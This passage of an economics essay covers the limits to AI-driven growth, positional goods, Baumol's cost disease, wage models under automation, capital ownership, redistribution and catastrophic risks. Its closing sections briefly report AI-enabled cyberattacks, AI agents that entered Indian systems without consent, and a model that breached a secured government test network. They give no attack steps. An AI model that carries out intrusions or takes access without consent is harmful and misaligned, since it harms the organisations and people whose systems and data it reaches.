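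A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that advanced chip factories may be too complex and slow to build for their output to double every year. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital and that investors could compensate for long construction times by starting more factories. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a shortage of even a cheap input can stop production. Later in the series, he concedes that chips, robots and other complex machines could limit growth more than energy does.

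Permits and building times cause a different kind of delay. If new capital takes τ years to become productive, people have to pay for it out of the output of a smaller, earlier economy. With everything reinvested and nothing wearing out, growth then satisfies

g = a e^(−gτ).

When a = 0.8, the economy doubles in about ten months with no delay. The doubling time rises to 22 months with a two-year delay, 2.9 years with a five-year delay and 4.3 years with a ten-year delay. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI eliminates permit delays, but governments decide how long permits take. Even with a ten-year delay, the economy in this model grows by about 17 percent a year, so slow permits could prevent explosive growth, but growth would still be far above today's rate.

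Some skilled work, such as connecting a factory to the grid, may still need people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This holds only if the people who switched became as good at the task as those already doing it. In the first years, before most of the robots were built, a shortage of installers could slow growth considerably.

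The least certain quantity is the share of output that people would reinvest. Another reader of Binder's series asks who would buy a car every other day. Binder expects companies and countries to keep reinvesting because rivals would overtake any that stopped, and a two-year lead would mean four times the production. That is plausible for states in an arms race, but less so for pensioners who own shares and want to spend the dividends. Investors would also have to pay for the first robot factories before they knew whether the robots worked well enough.

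Minerals are a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of American output, so even a large rise in copper prices would hardly slow growth. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. With solar or nuclear power instead, Binder's fully automated economy would take about a year and a half to double. His solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees is not enough.

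### Energy and waste heat

A power source can multiply only as fast as it generates the energy that went into building it. For solar power, Binder estimates that this takes about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he also sketches a system of very thin panels that could double in weeks, though each panel would last only a year. The system depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, but it suggests that physics would allow much faster growth than current equipment does.

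The planet itself sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 18 terawatts of energy. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year and each unit of output took as much energy as now, energy use would rise roughly a thousandfold in 26 years:

| Years of growth | Energy use, in terawatts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | Today |
| 9 | 190 | About 3 percent of what solar panels on all the world's land could supply |
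| 22 | 5,800 | Nearly all that those panels could supply |
| 26 | 16,500 | About 14 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs |
| 34 | 135,000 | More than all of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs |

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Davidson and Hadshar note that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced much more energy than it receives from the sun, but heat would become a problem well before that point. If the 16,500 terawatts came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, they would add about 32 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about eight times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The Earth would have to warm by roughly 8°C to radiate that much extra heat into space, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably increase the warming. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight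 that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but a shortage of land would limit them before heat did.

Efficiency gains would only postpone the limit. If production grew 30 percent a year, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would delay it by less than nine years. Even that improvement would be hard to achieve for basic materials, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. But prosperity could keep growing after physical production reached the limit, because output can gain value without using more energy, for example when a drug works better or a house has a better layout.

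It is also far above what abundance would require. Binder thinks that ten times today's output could make everyone as well off as a wealthy American. If energy use rose in proportion, it would equal only 0.15 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots, or more than 10,000 per person, if each used as little power as a human body.

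Beyond that, production would have to leave the planet. The sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but beaming more of it down would not help, because it would still turn into heat here. Factories in space could lose heat only by radiating it, so a one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature would need about a square kilometre of radiators. Even so, space is better suited to computing than to making bricks, because sending data back to Earth costs almost nothing.

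## What stays scarce when production is cheap

Robots could build many more houses, but they could not put every house on the seafront. The economist Fred Hirsch described this kind of limit in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, whose output can keep growing as productivity rises, and a positional part. The University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche* quotes his definition of positional goods, which are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or lose their value when too many people use them. An empty coastal road is an example of the second kind, because it fills up once everyone can afford to drive there.

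### Goods that automation cannot multiply

Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one. The 100 families who bid most get them, and the price settles near what the next family would pay, say $500,000. If every income rises tenfold and families bid the same share of their income, the price rises to $5 million, but the same 100 families get the houses. If incomes rise unevenly, a family that is five times as rich as before can lose its house to one that is twenty times as rich as before.

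Technology can slightly ease a shortage of good land. A faster train brings more villages within half an hour of the city, and engineers can build islands. But fast routes also get congested. Philip Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) lists restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets among the goods that will stay scarce, along with natural beaches and historical artefacts.

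Rank will always be scarce, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Education gives people both knowledge and rank. An AI tutor might teach every child as well as the best school does now, but it could not get them all into the most selective university. In the University of Ferrara notes, Hirsch's son Donald recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online for everyone, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Even toys can confer rank. He reports that the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on toys between 1968 and 1995, to about seven times what the poorest fifth spent.

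Some contests could use up a lot of AI's output without making people better off. If both sides in a lawsuit get a thousand times as much legal work, one of them still loses. Trammell thinks extra legal work might eventually become useless, because the evidence would decide the case. Extra military spending might not become useless in this way, because the side with the larger army may keep winning however large both armies become.

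Original works stay scarce because a copy does not have the same history. A machine might copy a Rembrandt down to the last brushstroke, but Rembrandt would not have painted the copy. Human attention stays scarce because a day has 24 hours. Each hour of undivided attention that one person receives takes an hour of someone else's time, so people cannot on average receive more than they are willing to give. An AI can listen for as long as someone likes, but this does not help a person who wants attention from another human.

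Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, finds Hirsch too pessimistic. Lee has a point, because growth also creates new places to live and new things to be good at, and losing a contest matters less to someone who lives comfortably. These effects make competition for rank less painful, but they don't end it.

### Baumol's cost disease

A service can become expensive because other things have become cheap, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into industries where productivity grows quickly and industries where it grows slowly. Workers can move between them, so wages in both tend to rise together. A string quartet still needs four players for as long as it did in Beethoven's day, but it must now pay them enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, as Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William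 Baumol's Cost Disease* explains.

Helland and Tabarrok (2019) calculate that one performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826, measured in the other goods that people gave up for it. The players were no less productive, but workers elsewhere had become far more so. Helland and Tabarrok call this effect, known as the cost disease, a blessing because a society that has it can afford more concerts as well as more of everything else.

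It does limit how much richer automation can make people. Suppose they spend half of their income on things that machines can make, and the price of those things falls by 90 percent. If σ between the two halves is 0.5, the cost of living falls to

(0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.5 × 1^0.5)² = 0.43

of its former level. The same income then buys about 2.3 times as much, not ten times as much. People buy 4.8 times as much of the cheap goods and 1.5 times as much of the rest, and about three quarters of their spending now goes to the rest.

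This calculation assumes that the rest can expand without becoming more expensive, as it might if former factory workers became nurses. Nobody can expand the seafront. If the other half of spending went on things in fixed supply, the gain would be smaller:

| | The rest can expand | The rest is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards when machine-made goods become ten times as cheap (left) or plentiful (right) | 2.3 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
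| Share of spending that goes to the rest | 76% | 91% |
| Living standards if machine-made goods became free | 4 times today's | 2 times today's |

The gain therefore depends heavily on the size of the fixed part. If that part made up only a tenth of spending today, free machine-made goods would raise living standards tenfold instead of twofold.

In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that those with stagnant technology became relatively more expensive and produced a falling share of real output. Their growing weight in the economy tended to slow overall productivity growth.

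### Services that people want from other people

If machines could play the quartet, its high cost might disappear, unless the audience wanted human players. The economist Alex Imas expects many people to have such preferences. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), a Substack essay, he predicts that spending and jobs will move to a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per café.

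Imas argues that rising incomes matter more than relative prices. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. As people grew richer, they spent most of the extra money on things other than food. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between industries to higher incomes. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it assumes that rich and poor people facing the same prices would divide their spending in the same way. But the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth in 2022, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. These figures are only loosely related to Imas's claim, however, since someone may choose an expensive restaurant for its food or view rather than its waiters.

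Imas's experiments test the preference more directly. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2024) found that people were willing to pay more for a good when others could not have it. In one of the tests, described in Chicago Booth Review, 274 people could bid up to $15 for a custom T-shirt. When the researchers excluded some of them at random, the average bid of those who remained almost doubled. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a human artist but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that people see AI's work as something anyone could reproduce.

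The T-shirt result is better evidence for positional goods than for the relational sector. It shows that people enjoy having what others lack, and they could also get that enjoyment from owning land or a Rembrandt. The art prints do connect exclusivity to human work, but people own and display prints, whereas most of the jobs on Imas's list are services.

A preference for human work may also be weaker in practice than in surveys. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. Half believed that a well-known author had written it, and half knew that AI had. The second group rated the story as less authentic and less worthy of publication. Yet when the researchers stopped both groups halfway through and asked how much money they would pay, or how many minutes of dull typing they would do, to read the ending, the answers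 hardly differed, with no significant difference even among the 37 percent or so who said they would pay more for human writing. The sums were under 50 cents and nobody else saw the choice, so the experiment does not rule out a premium for a signed novel or a gift. In a study of art reported by Columbia Business School, people valued a human-made label more highly only when AI art was there for comparison.

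People may come to prefer machines even for work that now seems personal. Trammell's Forethought essay points out that many passengers would rather ride in a driverless Waymo than with an Uber driver. He thinks the main thing people give up for human services will be their time. Someone who spends an evening at a mediocre human performance could have spent it on something better, so they may turn down even a free ticket. Imas's list includes clergy, but Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects believers to take questions about scripture to AI, because the best systems already know the texts better than any priest. He does, however, expect people to care more about a thinker's or singer's human story and presence.

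The preference for people will probably last longest where customers want the relationship itself. A patient may want the most accurate diagnosis, whether a doctor or an AI makes it, but want a person to sit with her while she takes in the news. Many jobs combine both kinds of task, so the future size of the relational sector is very hard to estimate. Much of this criticism does not refute Imas's central claim, because he accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

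### Whether people can have enough

His forecast is more likely to hold if people can get enough of what machines make. Trammell shows this with a simple formula for a person's satisfaction, where K is the amount of machine-made goods she has and L the amount of human services:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

An economy could spend nearly all its money on human services while getting most of its well-being from machines. In a model where machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and prices reflect what the last unit adds. If every person has one unit of human services, these take 12 percent of spending when each person also has 2 units of machine-made goods, 52 percent with 5 units and 99 percent with 10. In that last case, machines still provide 94 percent of all satisfaction.

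Trammell does not expect this to happen, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, they got cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, as companies invented other drinks. An AI that could design new products would give people more ways to spend money on machines. Imas replies that singers are too narrow a comparison, since education and care are already large parts of the economy.

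People can have enough of particular things, such as bread, and enough income to prefer more free time. Cowen notes that they have taken much of their extra leisure as longer retirement instead of the short working week that Keynes predicted. But Keynes's relative needs have no obvious limit, and neither does the wish to live longer or to help others. Retirement suggests that many people stop wanting more income if they have to work more to get it, but it is weak evidence of what they would want if the extra goods required no work.

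### Scarcity created by law

Zoning limits what people may build on a plot, so it can preserve a housing shortage that robots would otherwise relieve. Suppose a plot costs $1 million and robots cut the cost of building one home from $300,000 to $30,000. If the law allows one house, its total cost falls by 21 percent, from $1.3 million to $1.03 million. If it allows 20 flats, the cost of each falls by 77 percent, from $350,000 to $80,000. Permission for 20 flats would raise the price of the plot and reduce this saving, but the price would rise less if the city changed the rules for many plots at once.

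Patents and copyright keep prices up for things that are cheap to copy. A pill may cost a few cents to make and sell for hundreds of dollars because no other company may sell it. The high price pays for research, so abolishing drug patents now would probably mean fewer new drugs. If AI made research much cheaper, shorter patents might be enough, though somebody would still have to pay for clinical trials. Cowen imagines a system closer to compulsory licensing for data that companies keep private, in which anyone could use the data for a fixed fee. He notes that even bankrupt firms hold unused data that contains no valuable secrets.

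Licensing limits who may do a job. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, a patient whose diagnosis costs a cent to produce must still wait for a doctor. The rule protects patients while software makes dangerous mistakes, but it becomes harder to defend if doctors make more of them than software does.

Law and nature can also limit the same good. A cap on carbon emissions makes permits scarce, but repealing it would not increase the amount of carbon the atmosphere can safely absorb. Where nature sets the limit, governments can still decide who benefits. For example, they can open a private beach to the public so that it serves thousands instead of ten families.

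### How close an economy could come

No level of AI could make every good free, because some goods, such as houses on a particular bay, would still be limited in number. But full automation with plentiful energy could make many manufactured goods too cheap to be worth charging for.

Meeting everyone's needs is much easier, because few needs are positional. A home can be sound, dry and warm without a sea view. If Wenger is right that the world already has enough physical capital to meet these needs, rich countries could do so with partial cognitive automation, or even without AI. Zoning and the distribution of income would be larger obstacles there than a lack of robots. Care for the old and sick is an exception, because it will take many hours of human work until robots improve.

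Even full automation might not eliminate human labour, because people might choose to pay for human company. If everyone wanted five hours a week of another person's undivided attention, the average person would have to provide five hours a week. That is a third of the 15-hour working week that Keynes imagined, though many people might enjoy the work.

Wants are harder to meet than needs, and they cannot all be met, because two people who both want to be first cannot both succeed. Wenger writes on Continuations that abundance, by which he means meeting wants as well as needs, is achievable in the long run, but this cannot be literally true. Full automation could satisfy most wants for things that machines can make, and so bring an economy close to post-scarcity in the looser sense of meeting most wants. How close it felt would depend on how much people still cared about their unmet wants.

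## Who receives the output: wages, ownership and transfers

Full automation could produce most of what people want, but a family can buy it only if it has an income. Most families now get their income from work, and wages make up about 60 percent of American national income. Automation first moves income between occupations and later from workers to owners.

Suppose an accounting firm replaces a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year with software that costs $10,000. The $10,000 goes to the owners of the software and of the data centre it runs on. The other $50,000 goes to the firm's owners at first, and to its customers once rival firms buy the same software and cut prices. Some customers spend the savings on new kitchens, so part of the bookkeeper's old pay goes to fitters and electricians. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, office wages fall by more than a tenth while other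 wages rise by a third.

If robots later learn to fit kitchens, the money spent on that work will go to the robots' owners instead of to workers. As people do fewer tasks, more of the money saved through automation goes to owners of capital. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that automation has always made capital more important, so theories that explain inequality only by differences in wages are incomplete.

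### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what this does to wages. Automation raises wages by putting more machinery behind each person's work, and lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. To compare the two effects, measure machines K and workers L so that one unit of either does the same amount of work on a task that both can do. Let p be the share of tasks that machines can do. With σ at 0.5, output Y and the wage w are

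1/Y = p²/K + (1−p)²/L

w = (Y(1−p)/L)²

These formulas hold until p reaches K/(K+L). Up to that point, people are scarcer than machines and earn more than a machine. Beyond it, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone, so some people have to do the same work as machines for the same pay.

Korinek and Suh start from an economy like today's, in which machines do 61 percent of tasks and workers receive 66 percent of income. With their numbers, and no other change in technology, wages come out as follows (today's wage is 100):

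| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with today's capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 209 |
| 70% | 83 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 468 |
| 95% | 36 | 182 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

With today's capital, wages are already close to their peak, and further automation lowers them. With ten times as much capital, wages peak at about five and a half times today's level, when machines can do roughly 85 percent of tasks, and then fall. At full automation, the amount of capital doesn't affect wages, because another worker adds no more to output than another machine.

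Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year, as they have for a century. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years end, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it cannot do. Wages collapse at first, then recover from about the ninth year, when investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

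The fourth version, which is the closest to full cognitive automation, suggests that a fall in wages at that level could be temporary, though wages could take nine years to rise again. The exact dates mean little, because the model treats all workers as identical and lets them change tasks instantly.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, which keeps growing. Nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the job. This cap applies even to jobs that people keep. Restrepo suggests that the economy could keep growing without more live performance or hospitality, so firms might never automate this work, but only because wages there would be too low to make automation worthwhile. As computing power grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards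 zero. If computers could do the work of ten people for every living worker, workers would receive at most an eleventh of all income. If computers could do the work of a thousand, workers would receive at most about 0.1 percent.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo's earlier economy has no computing power, so the people in his zone give up nothing by leaving the machines behind, whereas today's workers would give up a great deal. In Korinek and Suh's model, a wage of 36 is exactly what people would earn with no machines, so wages could fall by almost two thirds from today's level without breaking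 Restrepo's rule. He also limits the rule to economies where computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to the next. If the limit is how good the software is, a breakthrough can cut a profession's pay overnight, while people whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums.

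A low wage could still buy a lot. A $30,000 robot that worked 8,000 hours a year for five years would cost 75 cents an hour before power and repairs, and nobody would pay a person much more than the robot's full cost for the same work. Food and clothes made by such robots would be very cheap too, but a flat near the city centre might not be. Korinek and Suh find that when scarce inputs such as land or minerals take 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow version. But wages in both models can keep growing after full automation if AI also improves technology, because everyone's work then produces more. Neither model combines the two forces, so neither shows whether wages would end up above or below today's.

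A government could prevent the collapse in wages by reserving some work for people, such as judging or preaching. In the 20-year version, holding back automation from year 14 keeps wages growing and sacrifices little output at first, but eventually it sacrifices nearly all of the output that full automation would have brought. Automating fully and sharing the proceeds would sacrifice far less.

### Who owns the machines

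The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Equipment was worth little without workers to use it, so when the rich bought more of it, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

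Suppose one family's investments grow by 10 percent a year and another's by 7 percent. The first family's wealth relative to the second's grows fourfold in 50 years and sixteenfold in a century. But after 50 years the second family is also 29 times as rich as it was at the start. A family with nothing to invest gains nothing from these returns. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent own no shares. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City does not become more productive when factories automate. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors. The share of American corporate capital in privately held firms has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

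Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) points out that this claim and the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero involve many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries coordinate.

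The claim about labour's share is sound for full automation, which Trammell and Patel assume, but much weaker for anything less. If buyers keep wanting human teachers and nurses, as Imas expects, some income will keep going to workers. The claim about the tax is too strong, because a government could also give people capital directly. Taxing capital also slows growth more when capital drives all growth. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, a 25 percent tax on income from capital, after depreciation, would raise about 20 percent of output. If the government paid this out and investors responded as the model assumes, growth would fall from 18 to 13 percent a year. After 20 years, output would be about 60 percent lower than without the tax, though still more than ten times its starting level.

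### What a fifth of output would pay

The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year and has about 340 million people. If the government divided 20 percent of output equally, each person would receive the following amounts, in today's prices:

| Output | Total paid out | Per person, per year | Family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $6 trillion | $17,600 | $71,000 |
| Three times today's | $18 trillion | $53,000 | $212,000 |
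| Ten times today's | $60 trillion | $176,000 | $706,000 |

At today's output, this would be a very expensive basic income. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that even $15,000 a year for everyone would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. That amount would still leave a person living alone just short of the poverty line, and is less than two thirds of what a retired worker typically gets from Social Security. If it replaced existing benefits, many pensioners and disabled people would be worse off.

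The same share of output buys more in a larger economy. If output were five times today's level, a fifth of it would give each person as much as the whole economy now produces per head. In the simple task model with σ at 0.5, full cognitive automation would fall short of that level, raising output at most 2.8-fold. A tenfold rise would require robots. Part of the money would also go into higher rents and land prices.

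Elon Musk promises something like the bottom row. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he said that the most likely outcome by far was an age of abundance with "universal high income" instead of universal basic income (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). He added that robots and superintelligence could give people everywhere better medical care than he gets now. He had used the phrase "universal high income" at a British summit in 2023 without explaining how it differs from basic income. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, says the difference is one of scale, with machines producing so much that everyone could live well, and notes that Musk has also suggested money may matter less.

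Musk has not said who would pay. If the high income is a payment, some government has to tax the owners of the robots, who would include Musk, or own the robots itself. If he means that low prices will make everyone rich, people with no income still could not afford even very cheap goods, and low prices would not help anyone compete for land. He also told reporters that jobs would change rather than disappear, as they did when digital computers replaced people who calculated bank interest by hand. If so, most people would still earn wages, and it is unclear why they would need a universal income. The table shows that the promised income is affordable at ten times today's output, but providing it would depend on taxes or ownership as well as better robots.

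### Taxes, jobs and shares

Under current American tax law, the government would collect little of the gain. In the second of four 30-year scenarios that Dynan and her colleagues examine, AI makes GDP 16 percent higher than it would otherwise be, and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people, partly as wages. In the fourth, GDP is 35 percent higher, the extra income goes entirely to capital owners in that fifth, and 6 percent of workers lose their jobs permanently. Federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP in both scenarios, even though the fourth has twice the extra productivity growth. The richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, but Dynan and her colleagues estimate that AI's returns to capital would be taxed at only about 15 percent. If those returns were taxed at 25.9 percent, debt in the fourth scenario would be lower by 94 percent of GDP.

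Even this scenario is far from Musk's. If GDP rose 35 percent from today's level and a fifth of the gain were shared equally, each person would receive about $6,000 a year.

As long as automation mainly moves income between occupations, the most useful policies help people change jobs. American unemployment insurance typically replaces half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which is short for someone who has to learn a new trade. Wage insurance instead tops up the pay of people who accept a worse-paid job. A small American programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half of the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, and studies found that it got people back to work sooner. The programme has been closed to newly laid-off workers since 2022. Training has a mixed record, though courses tied to local employers' needs have raised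 trainees' earnings for years afterwards.

These measures help little if there are no jobs to move to. Dynan and colleagues then consider public employment, especially in care for children and old people, which needs little equipment and which many families can't afford. They also consider earlier retirement, higher taxes on capital and taxes on consumption. A consumption tax discourages investment less than a capital tax does, but owners who reinvest nearly everything would pay little of it while owning more each year. If an economy reinvested half of its output, a consumption tax that raised 20 percent of GDP would take 40 percent of everything people consumed.

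Public ownership of capital has an advantage when nobody knows which scenario will come, because the public's income from it would grow as labour's share of national income shrank, without a new law. Suppose a national fund owned a fifth of the country's capital. It would earn about 8 percent of national income today, when capital receives about 40 percent, and close to 20 percent if labour's share fell to zero. Politicians would also find it harder to sell the fund than to cut a tax rate, and companies that hide profits from tax collectors would not want to hide them from shareholders. The difficulty is acquiring the shares. If the fund borrows to buy them after investors have priced in the boom, it pays for most of the gain in advance and loses money if the boom disappoints. A government could instead ask companies to pay some of their taxes in shares, or put the shares into accounts that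 people own themselves. Dynan and colleagues warn that people with full control of such accounts might make bad investments, while politicians who control a fund might use it to do favours for friends.

### Whether voters would let it happen

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andy Hall warns that voters who are shut out of a boom may stop it. Dynan and colleagues also think public resistance could slow AI's spread enough to make its economic effects small. They cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

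Higher output makes it easier to compensate workers who lose income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output rises by 32 percent, but office workers lose about a quarter of their earnings through lower pay and unemployment. If they earn roughly the average wage, their loss comes to 9 percent of GDP. Less than a third of the gain in output would compensate them in full, leaving the rest for everyone else.

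That is a good reason to think compensation would be affordable, but a poor reason to expect it to happen. The median American's income, adjusted for inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes. The gains would also go to owners, who could use them to resist taxation, and workers may lose political influence along with their jobs. Cash might not satisfy voters either. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent thought a future in which robots did almost every job would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent a monthly payment. If a government waited for mass unemployment before offering either, people would probably demand that it stop the machines first.

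### Countries that own little of the capital

A dividend paid to Americans would do nothing for people in Bangladesh. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could combine imported modern equipment with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end under full automation, when cheap labour would no longer be an advantage. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

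Poorer countries could lose export work well before that. If AI answers customers' calls for less than an agent in Manila, the Philippines loses some of the foreign currency it uses to buy fuel, medicine and machinery. Low wages would protect factory workers for longer, since a robot that costs $5 an hour does not replace someone who earns $2, though one that costs 75 cents an hour might.

Some countries have other things to sell. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states, and sunny or mineral-rich countries could earn a lot from an economy that needs much more energy and metal. People everywhere could also benefit from nearly free medical advice and teaching, which need little more than a phone. But surgery, housing and roads require physical equipment that somebody has to pay for.

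The world produces about $115 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. A tax of a fifth of that, divided equally, would pay each person $2,800 a year. At ten times the output, it would pay $28,000, enough for a comfortable life in most places. No institution has the power to collect such a tax. If the United States shared a fifth of its output with the whole world, each person would get about $730 a year at today's output and $7,300 at ten times as much. American voters would have to agree to give up 96 percent of the dividend they would get if the money were shared only among Americans.

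## Catastrophic risks that can arrive before abundance

The weak links that delay abundance are also targets for attackers. Jones makes this argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and puts it most simply in the interview that McDowell published. AI has to strengthen nearly every link in a chain of twenty to bring large gains, but an attacker can make the chain useless by breaking one. In 1986, the failure of a $25 rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

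Jones is more worried than he was a year earlier, because he realised that only AI's benefits have to wait for the slowest links. He had found weak links reassuring because they could delay AI's effects by twenty or thirty years, which would give people time to prepare for its dangers as well as for the loss of jobs.

The task model shows how lopsided gains and losses can be. Suppose that a sector accounts for 2 percent of costs, as software roughly does, that σ is 0.5 and that nobody moves between sectors. If the sector's output changes to x times today's level, total output Y, as a multiple of today's, is given by

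1/Y = 0.02/x + 0.98.

An infinite x raises total output by 2 percent. Losing 90 percent of the sector makes x equal to 0.1 and cuts total output by about 15 percent. Other values of σ give very different answers:

| What happens to the sector | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes infinitely productive | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| It loses half of its output | −3% | −2% | −1.5% |
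| It loses 90 percent | −51% | −15% | −7% |
| It loses 99 percent | −95% | −66% | −19% |

When σ is 0.75, losing 90 percent of the sector does about as much harm as infinite productivity does good. The argument therefore holds only if σ is low, the loss is nearly total, or both.

### Stocks, repair and defence

The table also treats the damage as permanent. If total output instead fell by 15 percent for only six days, the country would lose about 0.25 percent of a year's output, and a lasting 2 percent gain would make up for that in about six and a half weeks. Hospital generators, shop stock and the cash people carry provide reserves at first. These run out, but by then people have usually found substitutes, so σ is lower in the first days of a crisis than some months later.

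An attack on Britain's benefits department in November 2026 did much less harm than the chain comparison would suggest. For six days it took down the online platform for universal credit, a benefit millions of people receive, and online pension services were still offline when that platform returned, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). But payments continued, and local offices and phone lines stayed open. An attack that stopped the payments would have been far more serious. The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding.

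Incomplete repairs can also fail to stop attackers. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found that criminals using AI returned to companies that had fixed only some of their weaknesses and attacked them again on a larger scale, as Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*.

AI helps defenders too, but they have to use it everywhere. If each of the twenty links in a chain has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking in a given year, the chain has an 18 percent chance of failing that year. Suppose AI makes attacks more powerful, and defenders hold nineteen links at 1 percent but neglect the last one, whose risk rises to 20 percent. The chain's risk then nearly doubles, to 34 percent.

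Jones's argument holds for harms that people can't repair at all or can't repair as fast as they spread. It is much less convincing for an ordinary outage, even an expensive one.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks become a serious danger at the level of partial cognitive automation, because they need no robots and computers can check whether each step has worked. AI has already reached that point. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, published its hardest test so far. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, which security specialists had reviewed. The network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models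 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

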